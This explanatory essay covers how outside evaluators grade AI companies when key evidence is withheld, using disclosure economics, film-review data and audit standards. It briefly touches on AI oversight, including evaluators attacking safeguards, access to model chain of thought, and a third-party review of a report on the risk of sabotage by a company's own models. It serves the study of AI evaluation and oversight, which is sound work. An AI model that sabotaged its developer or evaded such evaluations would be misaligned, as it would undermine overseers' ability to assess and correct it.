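# How third-party evaluators grade AI systems when they see only part of the evidence

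## What outside evaluators grade and what they can see

A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests the company's models or judges its safety practices. Some evaluators publish letter grades for whole companies. Others publish test results for a single model or review a company's own risk report. Nearly all of them work without some of the relevant evidence because the company keeps it non-public. Non-public information is anything relevant that the company has not published, from the files that make up a model to the minutes of board meetings.

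The first example is the security of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own machines and disable the protections the company put around it. In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, said that its latest model might have dangerous biological and chemical capabilities. It also said, without offering evidence, that its security would stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing the model's critical information.

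In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard site AI Lab Watch, examined this claim and similar ones from other companies. He found xAI's claim very implausible because few technology companies are that secure, even Google does not claim to be, and on the day of the announcement the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations. Google DeepMind made the more modest claim that it had reached security level 2, which is low on a scale whose level 5 is meant to withstand attacks by states. It also gave no justification, but Stein-Perlman found the claim totally credible, though he thought level 2 was too weak for the models of the time.

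Judged only on the evidence they published, the two companies deserve the same grade for weight security. A grader who gives them different grades is drawing on general knowledge of the companies, which may well be right but is hard to write into a scoring rule. AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it. According to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the scorecard less credible.

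### Capabilities, safeguards and practices

Evaluators can grade a model's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes the usual methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its testers ask a model questions and score the answers against a rubric written by experts. They give the model software tools and ask it to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. They also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary resources such as internet search, and measure how much better the first group does at a task. A high score may be worrying if the task was a step towards a cyberattack.

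Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from doing harm. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, add classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous outputs), and guard the weights against theft. Evaluators grade a safeguard by attacking it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes capability assessments and mitigation assessments as two stages of a developer's own risk assessment, and outsiders can contribute to either. Safeguards also make capabilities harder to measure. A model that refuses a question about a virus may still be able to answer it, so testers who want to measure that ability need a version that doesn't refuse.

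The importance of safeguards depends on what a model can do. Stein-Perlman says a company can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until about May 2025, the companies made the first argument. Over the following months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and from then on they relied on safeguards to argue that their models were safe. One of those safeguards was the security of the model weights, which outsiders can hardly inspect.

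Third, evaluators grade the company's practices, including who can stop a release, whether employees can raise safety concerns without retaliation, and whether the company tells a government about serious incidents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing models cannot replace examining these practices, since a system that only the company's own staff use can also do harm. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation from a test of one component.

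One company can get very different grades for different things. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms, which relies on how its model performs on safety benchmarks. It got an F for risk assessment, which looks at the dangerous-capability tests and outside reviews that a company arranges. The index doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. It does look at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks, but that is largely a separate issue, since a company can study its model's hacking skills carefully and still guard the weights badly.

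### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Evaluators do two different jobs, and Shlegeris, in notes he posted in 2026, complains that people keep conflating them. Some evaluators generate facts by running tests that produce new results. Others analyse evidence by judging what other people's results and claims show overall. He counts dangerous-capability tests as fact generation, along with penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system. Scorecards such as AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index are evidence analysis. So is the review that METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, wrote of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

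Outside evaluators sometimes review a developer's experiments because running their own would cost too much. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such case, around the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. The worry was that a malicious user could fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, until it became highly capable in biology or hacking. Testing this meant attempting it at large scale, with infrastructure that few organisations outside the big AI companies have. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and gave outside assessors several weeks to review its methods and results. It adopted some of the changes they recommended, which improved the work, and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

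Shlegeris suspects that much of the field will have to work this way. He thinks that during the period of greatest risk, third parties should generate only a fairly small share of the facts that matter, with the company reporting the rest. He also doubts that one organisation should both test the systems and assess the overall evidence, since the skills seem so different, and he names *Frontier AI Auditing* among the papers that conflate the two jobs. In that paper, Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to check a company's specific claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against a standard. Neither side has a track record. Different organisations could do the two jobs, so Shlegeris's division of labour looks compatible with most of the auditing proposal's aims.

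When access is poor, a tester runs a weaker test but still knows exactly what the test was, while an analyst has to decide whether to believe a reported number. The Future of Life Institute, which is in the analyst's position, concedes that it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Who the evaluators are

Scorecard makers compare companies, mostly using public material. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on nine companies and has a panel of seven experts grade it. Testing organisations examine the models themselves. A test of practical virology knowledge from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was part of the outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Government institutes such as the AI Security Institute run similar tests and can add national-security expertise.

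Auditors check a company's claims and conduct against a standard, with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not yet exist. The closest example they found was METR's sabotage review, which they placed at the lowest of their four assurance levels. These levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

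Demand for this work has grown quickly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six technology companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It also reports that evaluators work without uniform rules and that the companies they work for hold most of the power in the relationship. No evaluator can certify that an AI system is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for that in its early lessons, which date from before February 2025, and the researchers who spoke to NPR well over a year later were not much more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to use test results to learn much about settings other than the ones tested.

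### The evidence, from public to confidential

Brundage and colleagues list nearly forty kinds of material that an auditor might look at. Most of these fall under seven headings, ordered here roughly from material everyone can see to material almost nobody outside the company can see.

- Published documents. The main one is the system card, a report that a company issues with a new model to describe its properties and risks. Companies also publish research papers, legally required filings and safety frameworks, the policies in which they say what they will do as models become more dangerous. The company decides most of what goes in, and some system cards mention outside testers without naming them.

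- Survey answers. The Future of Life Institute emailed companies 35 questions in April 2026, on matters such as whistleblowing rules and the use of models inside the company. Five of the nine replied.

- Ordinary use of the model through an API. An application programming interface lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers, while the weights stay on computers that the company controls. Most evaluators get no more than this, and it can still put pressure on a claim. xAI said that its model refuses almost all harmful requests. Stein-Perlman pointed out that it did not refuse direct requests about synthesising the nerve agent sarin, though he allowed that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

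- Unreleased versions. Training checkpoints are snapshots of a model that the developer saves at points during training. "Helpful-only" versions answer any request, including harmful ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and it let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Such access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts arrangements of this kind into formal access levels.

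- Weights and training data. With the weights, an evaluator can study the computation inside the model as well as its answers. The training data, meaning the text, code, images and other material from which the model learned, can reveal whether the questions in a test were already in it. As of January 2026 evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals.

- Internal records. These include the results of tests that the company ran and did not publish, incident reports, logs of what deployed systems did, board minutes, and the messages in which staff approved a release or objected to it.

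- Staff interviews. Employees know how a written procedure works on a busy day, and whether people follow it. In the deeper assessments that had taken place by January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of one staff interview.

The items at the lower end of this list became somewhat more accessible to evaluators during 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Evaluators in this position are called embedded evaluators. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company's list of what they may access as needed, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems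 and conversations with the engineers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

The order is only rough. A company that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, releases something most companies keep private, but it can still withhold its incident records.

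### Why companies withhold evidence

Trade secrets come up most often in negotiations as the reason for limiting what evaluators see. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Even METR's embedded staff may not see the architecture (network design) of Anthropic's models. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat an unreleased model's outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using the model, as confidential. They also require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing.

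Companies also withhold evidence for security reasons, and often they are right to. A detailed account of a safeguard helps people who want to break it, and companies hold back parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to build a biological or chemical weapon. But they can apply this reason very broadly. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google describes its training data in a couple of lines and declines to give more "for security reasons", which an outsider can't check. Security is also a much better argument against publishing something than against showing it to one evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A description of how a company guards its weights would help thieves if it appeared in a system card, but would be of little use to them if only an auditor could read it, in a secure room.

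The law prevents companies from sharing some material, or at least gives them strong grounds to refuse. Anthropic does not share customer data or legally privileged information, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, with METR. Brundage and colleagues warn that legal barriers may also keep foreign auditors from examining a country's AI systems, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

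No company says it withholds information to avoid embarrassment. But a company that reports its own safety incidents can expect bad press, and Brundage and colleagues note that this could tempt developers to obscure important information and evaluators to soften their conclusions. They think legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining how little companies currently disclose. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in that view. They do not try to measure how much each motive contributes, which would be hard because any of these motives can lead a company to leave the same information out of a system card. Google DeepMind and xAI both left out the evidence for their security claims, and the omissions alone don't show whether either company had something to hide.

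## What a company's silence tells a grader

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that a seller gains nothing by withholding evidence about a product, because buyers will assume the worst. The argument depends on strict assumptions, and AI companies rarely satisfy all of them. When an assumption fails, a grader should penalize silence less, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much less.

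### The argument for assuming the worst

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can label the box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but can't lie. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. A seller with seven could have promised at least seven and charged more, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same logic, they conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Sellers foresee this, so they print the true number.

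Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, illustrate what economists call unravelling with an example that carries over to AI companies. Suppose the companies' true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company holds a test result that proves its own score. A reader who knows nothing else about a silent company gives it the average, 50, so every company above 50 does better by publishing. The companies still silent then lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a company at 0 has no reason to publish.

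The argument rests on four assumptions. First, readers can verify the evidence, so a company can withhold it but can't lie about it without being caught. Second, publishing costs nothing. Third, everyone knows that the company has the evidence. Fourth, readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and companies expect them to. If all four held, a law against lying would be enough, and governments would have little reason to require disclosure.

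Grossman assumes that buyers can check a seller's claim later, which is already a problem for claims about AI security. A seller can guarantee the weight of a diamond because anyone can weigh it after the sale. If a seller could have guaranteed a claim but didn't, buyers treat the claim as if the seller had said nothing. By that standard, xAI and Google DeepMind both count as silent about the security of their model weights.

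Grossman also considers qualities that are too expensive to verify, such as how well a car is built. The seller can still offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than full coverage. An AI company could similarly promise to pay if someone stole its weights. This would be a weak guarantee, because a theft might go unnoticed and the company might be unable to pay for the resulting harm.

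Companies more often publish part of their evidence than none of it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models this case as a salesman who has many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. Say a company has run ten safety tests and publishes three scores, 90, 85 and 70, which average about 82. If the other seven scores could lie anywhere from 0 to 70, a reasonable guess for each is 35, and the estimated average over all ten tests drops to 49.

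But the reader has to know that there were ten tests. Milgrom points out that his main result gives the buyer an extreme power of verification, because the buyer can check both the data and the salesman's statement that there is nothing more to report. An outside reader of a system card usually can't do that.

### When publishing has a cost

Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points from its grade, perhaps because it reveals a trade secret or takes up a lot of staff time. The company then publishes only if its true score is more than 10 points above the score readers give to silence.

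Companies that score below a cutoff c stay silent. Readers who understand this estimate a silent company's score at c/2, halfway between 0 and the cutoff. A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so c − 10 = c/2 and c = 20. Companies below 20 stay silent, and readers estimate them at 10. When scores are evenly spread, the cutoff is twice the cost, and the estimate for a silent company equals the cost. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes, and readers again estimate a silent company at 50.

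The economist Robert Verrecchia proved a more general result in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his finding that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold that information must reach before a firm will release it. Verrecchia later showed that the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more damage. A grader should therefore penalise a company more for withholding an exact measurement of how often its model refuses dangerous requests than for withholding a vague staff impression of its security culture.

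The cost of disclosure can also change with time. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu suggests that a secret may become less valuable to competitors, which lowers the threshold for disclosing it and could explain why some firms report late. An AI company may have a good reason to hide a testing method in the month it releases a model, but that reason is much less convincing two years later, when competitors have better methods.

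I measured the cost in points of grade, so it depends on how much the company cares about the grade.

A company may have an innocent reason for leaving a scorecard's survey unanswered. If no customer, investor or regulator pays attention to the scorecard, ten more points may not be worth even a day of a lawyer's time, and a grader can infer little about safety from the company's silence. A company might also withhold a result that would have improved its grade because it has other audiences. A test showing that a model is bad at biology, for example, would reassure a safety grader but put off a pharmaceutical customer.

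### When the company may have nothing to show

Costs don't explain every silence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move a firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. Managers were reluctant to release even this information. One explanation is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) models this situation.

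*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a simple example of how silence helps a seller. A seller tests a product, and the test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, which makes it look the same as a seller whose test was inconclusive. Buyers can't treat silence as proof of low quality, so they overestimate the bad product.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Let p be the share of companies that hold evidence, and assume that holding it has nothing to do with how safe a company is. Publishing is free again. Companies with evidence publish if their score is above a cutoff c and keep quiet otherwise. The silent companies are therefore a mixture:

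- A share 1 − p of all companies has no evidence, and these companies average 50.
- A share p × c/100 has evidence and hides it, and these companies average c/2.

The reader's estimate for a silent company is the average over both groups. It must equal c, because a company exactly at the cutoff gets the same score whether it publishes or not:

c = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (c/100) × (c/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (c/100)]

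Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

c = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

The cutoff is about 41 if half of the companies hold evidence and about 24 if 90% do. The table shows how the estimate changes as the share of companies without evidence falls.

| Companies without evidence | Estimate for a silent company | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
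|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Even when only one company in a hundred lacks evidence, that small doubt keeps the estimate for silent companies at 9 instead of 0. The estimate also describes most individual companies poorly. In the row for 10%, the silent companies that are hiding something average 12 and the ones with nothing to show average 50, so a score of 24 is too high for most of the first group and too low for much of the second. It is still the most accurate single number for a grader who can't tell the two groups apart.

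A grader can sometimes tell later whether a silent company was withholding a result or had none. Jung and Kwon suggest watching what managers do after investors learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared, they probably had it all along. Suppose a silent AI company's true score is 30 and readers estimate it at 41. An outside researcher breaks the company's safeguards, and the estimate drops to 15. The company now gains by publishing its internal result of 30, and does so the next day. Publishing it also shows that the company had been withholding a result below 41, unless it ran the test in response to the news, so the date of the test matters.

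### When readers are too trusting

The remaining assumption is about readers, and there is good evidence against it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested it with a simple experimental game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs, to compare what senders expected of receivers with what receivers did.

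Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be easier to fool, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, in their stated beliefs as well as their actions, so they seem to have misjudged what silence meant. This happened when receivers didn't get repeated feedback, which is worrying for AI grades because the public rarely finds out what a company withheld and so has few chances to learn.

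Films provide evidence from a real market. Studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they refuse, which the industry calls a cold opening. A studio can't plausibly claim not to know what its own film is like. Brown and colleagues collected data on all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics. Brown and colleagues converted critics' scores into percentiles, so quality is spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100, as in the examples above.

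The reported averages imply that the reviewed films scored about 53 and the withheld films about 21. A filmgoer who assumed a withheld film was average would have overestimated its score by nearly 30 points, while one who assumed the worst would have underestimated it by about 20. If studios had withheld exactly the worst 163 films, those films would have averaged about 6, so studios must have shown critics some terrible films and withheld some tolerable ones.

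Filmgoers don't seem to have made the full deduction. If they had, a withheld film would earn about as much as a reviewed film of the same quality. Brown and colleagues compared revenues, controlling for critics' and viewers' ratings, budget, advertising, number of cinemas and other factors. Withheld films earned about 6% more on their opening weekend in 2000–2005, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and about 35% more in 2006–2009. Studios may have noticed, because the share of films they withheld rose from about 6% to about 18% between the two periods. Viewers also rated withheld films lower than the critics' scores predicted, which fits the idea that people bought tickets expecting something better.

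The researchers warn that none of this proves that withholding a film raises its revenue, since studios may choose to withhold films that would have done well anyway. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), their main study, repeats the warning and puts the difference at 10–30% over the whole period. An earlier draft, using 856 films, found a difference of 15% in America but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This supports the researchers' explanation, since reviews have usually appeared by the time a film comes out on DVD. Together, the experiment and the film data are fairly strong evidence that many people don't read enough into silence.

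Delay may be a milder form of silence. *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?* (Follows) found that reviews published closer to a film's release had lower average scores. A safety report that arrives weeks after the model might deserve some of the same suspicion, although its writers may have been busy.

A careful grader's inference from silence should also depend on how trusting the public is. If the public gives every silent company a score of 50, every company below 50 has a reason to stay silent, and the silent companies average 25. A grader who gave them 0 because the theory predicts full unravelling would be wrong, since the theory assumes a more suspicious public than the one these companies face.

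### How far to mark a silent company down

A grader rarely knows how many companies hold evidence or what publishing would cost them, but can often count how many are silent. In the examples above, that count is nearly enough to estimate the silent companies' average. If half of all companies are silent purely because of costs, the silent ones average 25. If half are silent because some lack evidence and others withhold theirs to look as if they have none, the silent ones average 33. Any mixture of the two explanations gives a figure in between. When every company is silent, both explanations give 50, and silence doesn't distinguish one company from another. Nearly all companies are silent about model-weight security, so the Future of Life Institute's decision not to grade it is reasonable.

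These figures are probably too harsh for real companies. Studios withheld about 12% of films. The same calculations put the average for those films between 6 and 10, but it was actually 21. Companies keep quiet for many reasons that have little to do with quality, including habit and cautious lawyers. There are also only a few leading AI companies, so the number of silent ones is a rough guide at best.

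The estimate also depends on what the grader already knows. The figure of 24 out of 100 assumes the grader knows nothing else about the company. Suppose other evidence already places one company between 60 and 100 and another between 0 and 40, with every score in each range equally likely. If a tenth of comparable companies lack evidence and both companies stay silent, the grader should estimate about 70 for the first and about 10 for the second. Stein-Perlman's different verdicts on the security claims of Google DeepMind and xAI fit this pattern.

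A legal duty to test should make a grader more suspicious of silence. If the duty cuts the share of companies without evidence from 50% to 10%, the estimate for a silent company falls from 41 to 24. The effect is smaller if companies often ignore the law. A law that forbids disclosure should make a grader less suspicious, because the grader can't distinguish a company that can't publish its evidence from one that has none.

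A company's size is a weaker clue of the same kind. A company with thousands of staff and a dedicated safety team has almost certainly tested its main model for dangerous capabilities, while a start-up with twenty people may not have. Whether the lack of a test excuses the company depends on what is being graded. A grader assessing the model's capabilities simply lacks information if the company ran no test. But if the grade is for the company's risk assessment, not running the test is itself a failure, and the grader can mark the company down without interpreting its silence.

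A grader should infer less from a company's silence when there is a plausible security reason for withholding that particular item. A company might well keep the details of an excellent safeguard against biological misuse secret, but publishing the fact that an outside team failed to break it carries much less risk. The reason is also less believable if competitors publish the same kind of information, or if the company published it for an earlier model and stopped without explanation. A grader can often test the reason by offering to review the evidence in confidence. If the company agrees, the grader no longer has to guess, and if it refuses, the danger of publication can't be its only reason.

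## Four ways to treat missing evidence

Suppose a grader scores AI companies on ten equally weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100, and averages the results. One company provides evidence on six criteria, where its scores average 70, and withholds it on the other four. The grader has four basic options for handling the remaining 40% of the grade.

- Conservative grade. The grader treats the withheld evidence as unfavourable to the company. In the strictest version every withheld criterion scores 0, so the grade is (6 × 70 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 = 42.

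- Best-estimate grade. The grader fills each gap with the most accurate guess available. If that guess is 50, the grade is (6 × 70 + 4 × 50) ÷ 10 = 62.

- Grade range. The grader publishes the lowest and highest grades consistent with the evidence. The four gaps count as 0 at the bottom and 100 at the top, so the range is 42 to 82.

- No grade. The grader declines to give an overall grade and explains why.

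A best-estimate grade is only as accurate as the guess about the withheld criteria. A grader who knows nothing about them could reasonably guess 50. A grader who expects them to resemble the visible ones would guess 70, which makes the overall grade 70 too. A more suspicious grader might guess 33, which makes the overall grade about 55. A guess of 33 is right for a silent company if scores are evenly spread and a quarter of companies have nothing to disclose.

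Graders can also guess from general knowledge. OpenAI said nothing substantive about its security when it began relying on safeguards, so Stein-Perlman guessed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that the company was slightly above security level 2.

### When a company gains by disclosing

The four rules give the company different reasons to disclose a withheld item. The table shows what happens if that item would score s, assuming that disclosure has no drawbacks apart from its effect on the score and that the best estimate for each gap is 50.

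| Rule | Effect of disclosing the item | The company gains if |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative grade | Grade rises by s ÷ 10 | s is above 0 |
| Best-estimate grade | Grade changes by (s − 50) ÷ 10 | s is above 50 |
| Grade range | Bottom rises by s ÷ 10, top falls by (100 − s) ÷ 10 | Readers look mainly at the bottom, or s is high |
| No grade | None, until the grader has enough evidence to give a grade | The new grade is better than readers had assumed |

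If the item would score 30, disclosing it raises the conservative grade from 42 to 45, lowers the best-estimate grade from 62 to 60, and narrows the range from 42–82 to 45–75. A cautious customer who looks at the bottom of the range sees a 3-point improvement, while a journalist who takes the midpoint sees a 2-point drop.

The effect of withholding a grade is harder to predict because it depends on what people think of ungraded companies. Suppose the grader requires evidence for all ten criteria, and readers assume that an ungraded company would have scored 60. Disclosing only one of the four missing items doesn't help the company because it remains ungraded, while disclosing all four helps only if they average more than 45, which brings its grade above 60.

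### Incentives against accuracy

Buck Shlegeris describes the choice between a low default and a best guess as one between incentive compatibility and calibration. A rule is incentive-compatible if companies do best by disclosing. Grades are calibrated if they are right on average, so that companies graded 62 deserve about 62 on average.

Shlegeris argues that if graders use their best guess, any company that is doing surprisingly badly is better off hiding it. If they give low grades for poor access, readers can't take the grades at face value, and a company can say that the grader has no idea what is going on. He expects this claim to be especially convincing to the company's own employees and others who have seen more of the private evidence.

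Best-estimate grades can be unfair to companies that disclose more. Suppose two companies have identical true scores, 70 on six criteria and 30 on the other four. The company that discloses everything gets 54, while the one that hides its four bad results gets 62. Conservative grading reverses the order by lowering the second company's grade to 42.

A lower guess reduces the unfairness. With a guess of 33, the secretive company gets 55, almost the same as the otherwise identical open company. But a company whose hidden results would score 10 also gets 55, when its true grade is 46, so it gains 9 points by hiding them. Any guess above 0 benefits companies whose hidden results would score below it. Only a guess of 0 removes the incentive completely, and it would be accurate only if every company with results above 0 disclosed them, as happens in the simplest economic models.

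*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes a different argument that also favours a harsh default. If experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme might cause human extinction, the essay argues, the company should have to prove that it won't. The essay criticises evaluation organisations for reversing this burden by letting companies carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. Scoring missing evidence as 0 would put the burden back on the company, but a regulator could do that without a conservative grade, for example by requiring the bottom of a company's range to be above 60.

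The main drawback of a conservative grade is that readers can't tell a bad result from an unknown one. A company that discloses everything and averages 42 gets the same grade as the company in the example, which would deserve a 42 only if it scored 0 on all four withheld criteria. An insurer that set its premiums by these grades would overcharge nearly every company that withheld anything. Employees who know the real results would see that the grade is wrong, and might stop trusting the grader on the six criteria it did examine. AI Lab Watch lost some credibility at Google DeepMind in much the same way.

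Companies might still complain about a best-estimate grade. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gave Google a comparatively low score. A Google DeepMind spokesperson then told TIME in July 2025 that recent reports didn't account for all of the company's safety efforts. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. He also criticised it for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information.

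Google DeepMind could make the same complaint about any grade based on partial evidence. The obvious reply is to ask the company for the rest. If it provides the evidence, the low grade has served its purpose. That reply is much weaker when the company has a good reason to keep the evidence secret.

Shlegeris thinks it may be hard to persuade stakeholders to accept assessments that assume the worst, but that it may be possible and is plausibly worth trying. His dilemma is hardest for a grader who has to publish a single number, and several other fields have found ways to avoid publishing one.

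### How auditors report a gap

Financial auditors are not allowed to treat missing evidence as proof that a company's accounts are wrong. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish regulator's edition of an international standard, classifies each problem by whether the auditor found an error or failed to get enough evidence, and by whether the effects, or possible effects, are pervasive.

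| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

"Material" roughly means large enough to affect readers' decisions. Effects are "pervasive" if they spread beyond particular items in the accounts, could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding.

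In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts with a stated exception. The auditor writes "except for the effects" of the problem after finding an error, and "except for the possible effects" if evidence is missing. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why the evidence was unavailable. An adverse opinion, which rejects the accounts as a whole, requires sufficient evidence that they are wrong.

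By analogy, the company in the example would probably get a disclaimer, since four criteria out of ten are a substantial proportion of the grade. If it had withheld evidence on only one, a qualified grade might be enough. But one gap can be pervasive too, and the standard includes a sample report in which missing evidence about a single element leads to a disclaimer. For an AI company, that element might be the security of its model weights, if its whole safety argument depends on nobody stealing them.

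Auditors also consider who caused the gap. Sometimes the cause is outside the company's control, for example because a government has seized its records. If management restricts the evidence after the auditor has taken the job, the auditor must first ask management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to inform the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A refusal may also change the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud, and therefore how they investigate, but it can't by itself justify an adverse opinion.

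An AI grader has less leverage than a financial auditor. The law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, and lenders and investors read the result, so an auditor's disclaimer is serious for the company. An AI company may be content to go without a grade.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't approve individual items in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer. AI graders may need a milder version of this rule. Their criteria are easier to separate than items in a set of accounts, so publishing the six known scores is useful. But if a report gives no overall grade and prominently displays an average of 70 on the visible criteria, many readers will take 70 as the grade.

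### CDP's mark for non-disclosure

CDP, a charity that scores companies on the environmental information they report, leaves companies that don't respond off its main scale, which runs from A to D−. In 2024 it gave them an F, which it said did not reflect their environmental stewardship, but most readers would surely take an F to mean the worst performance. In its 2026 guidance, CDP uses "Did not disclose" instead, which is much harder to misread.

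A separate mark may put little pressure on companies. Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022) reports that more than 29,500 firms received an F that year, while just over 330 made the A list. A company has little reason to be embarrassed by a mark that so many others share. But CDP counted more than 22,100 companies that disclosed in 2025. It's unclear how much the mark contributed, because CDP also puts pressure on companies in other ways. Its *Campaigns* page describes one campaign in which financial institutions directly encourage companies to disclose.

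CDP is stricter once a company responds. BSI, a standards body, warns companies that blank fields lose points and that answering "unknown" can cap their score at a lower level. It recommends a calculated estimate with clear assumptions. These penalties are easier to defend than they would be on a safety scorecard because CDP scores the quality and maturity of disclosure, and a blank field is poor disclosure whatever the true answer is.

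The combination is awkward because a company that gives incomplete answers gets a D, while one that refuses to answer gets no score. This makes sense only if customers and investors treat "Did not disclose" as at least as bad as a D.

### Bounds for missing data

Statisticians face a similar problem when people don't answer a survey. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains a solution he first proposed in 1989. Suppose 60% of people answer a yes-or-no question and 70% of those say yes, which is 42% of the whole sample. The 40% who didn't answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yes answers lies between 42% and 82%. A grade range is calculated the same way, and its width always equals the share of the evidence that is missing.

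Surveying more people doesn't narrow these bounds if the same share refuses to answer. Similarly, testing the six visible criteria twice as thoroughly would make their average of 70 more reliable, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

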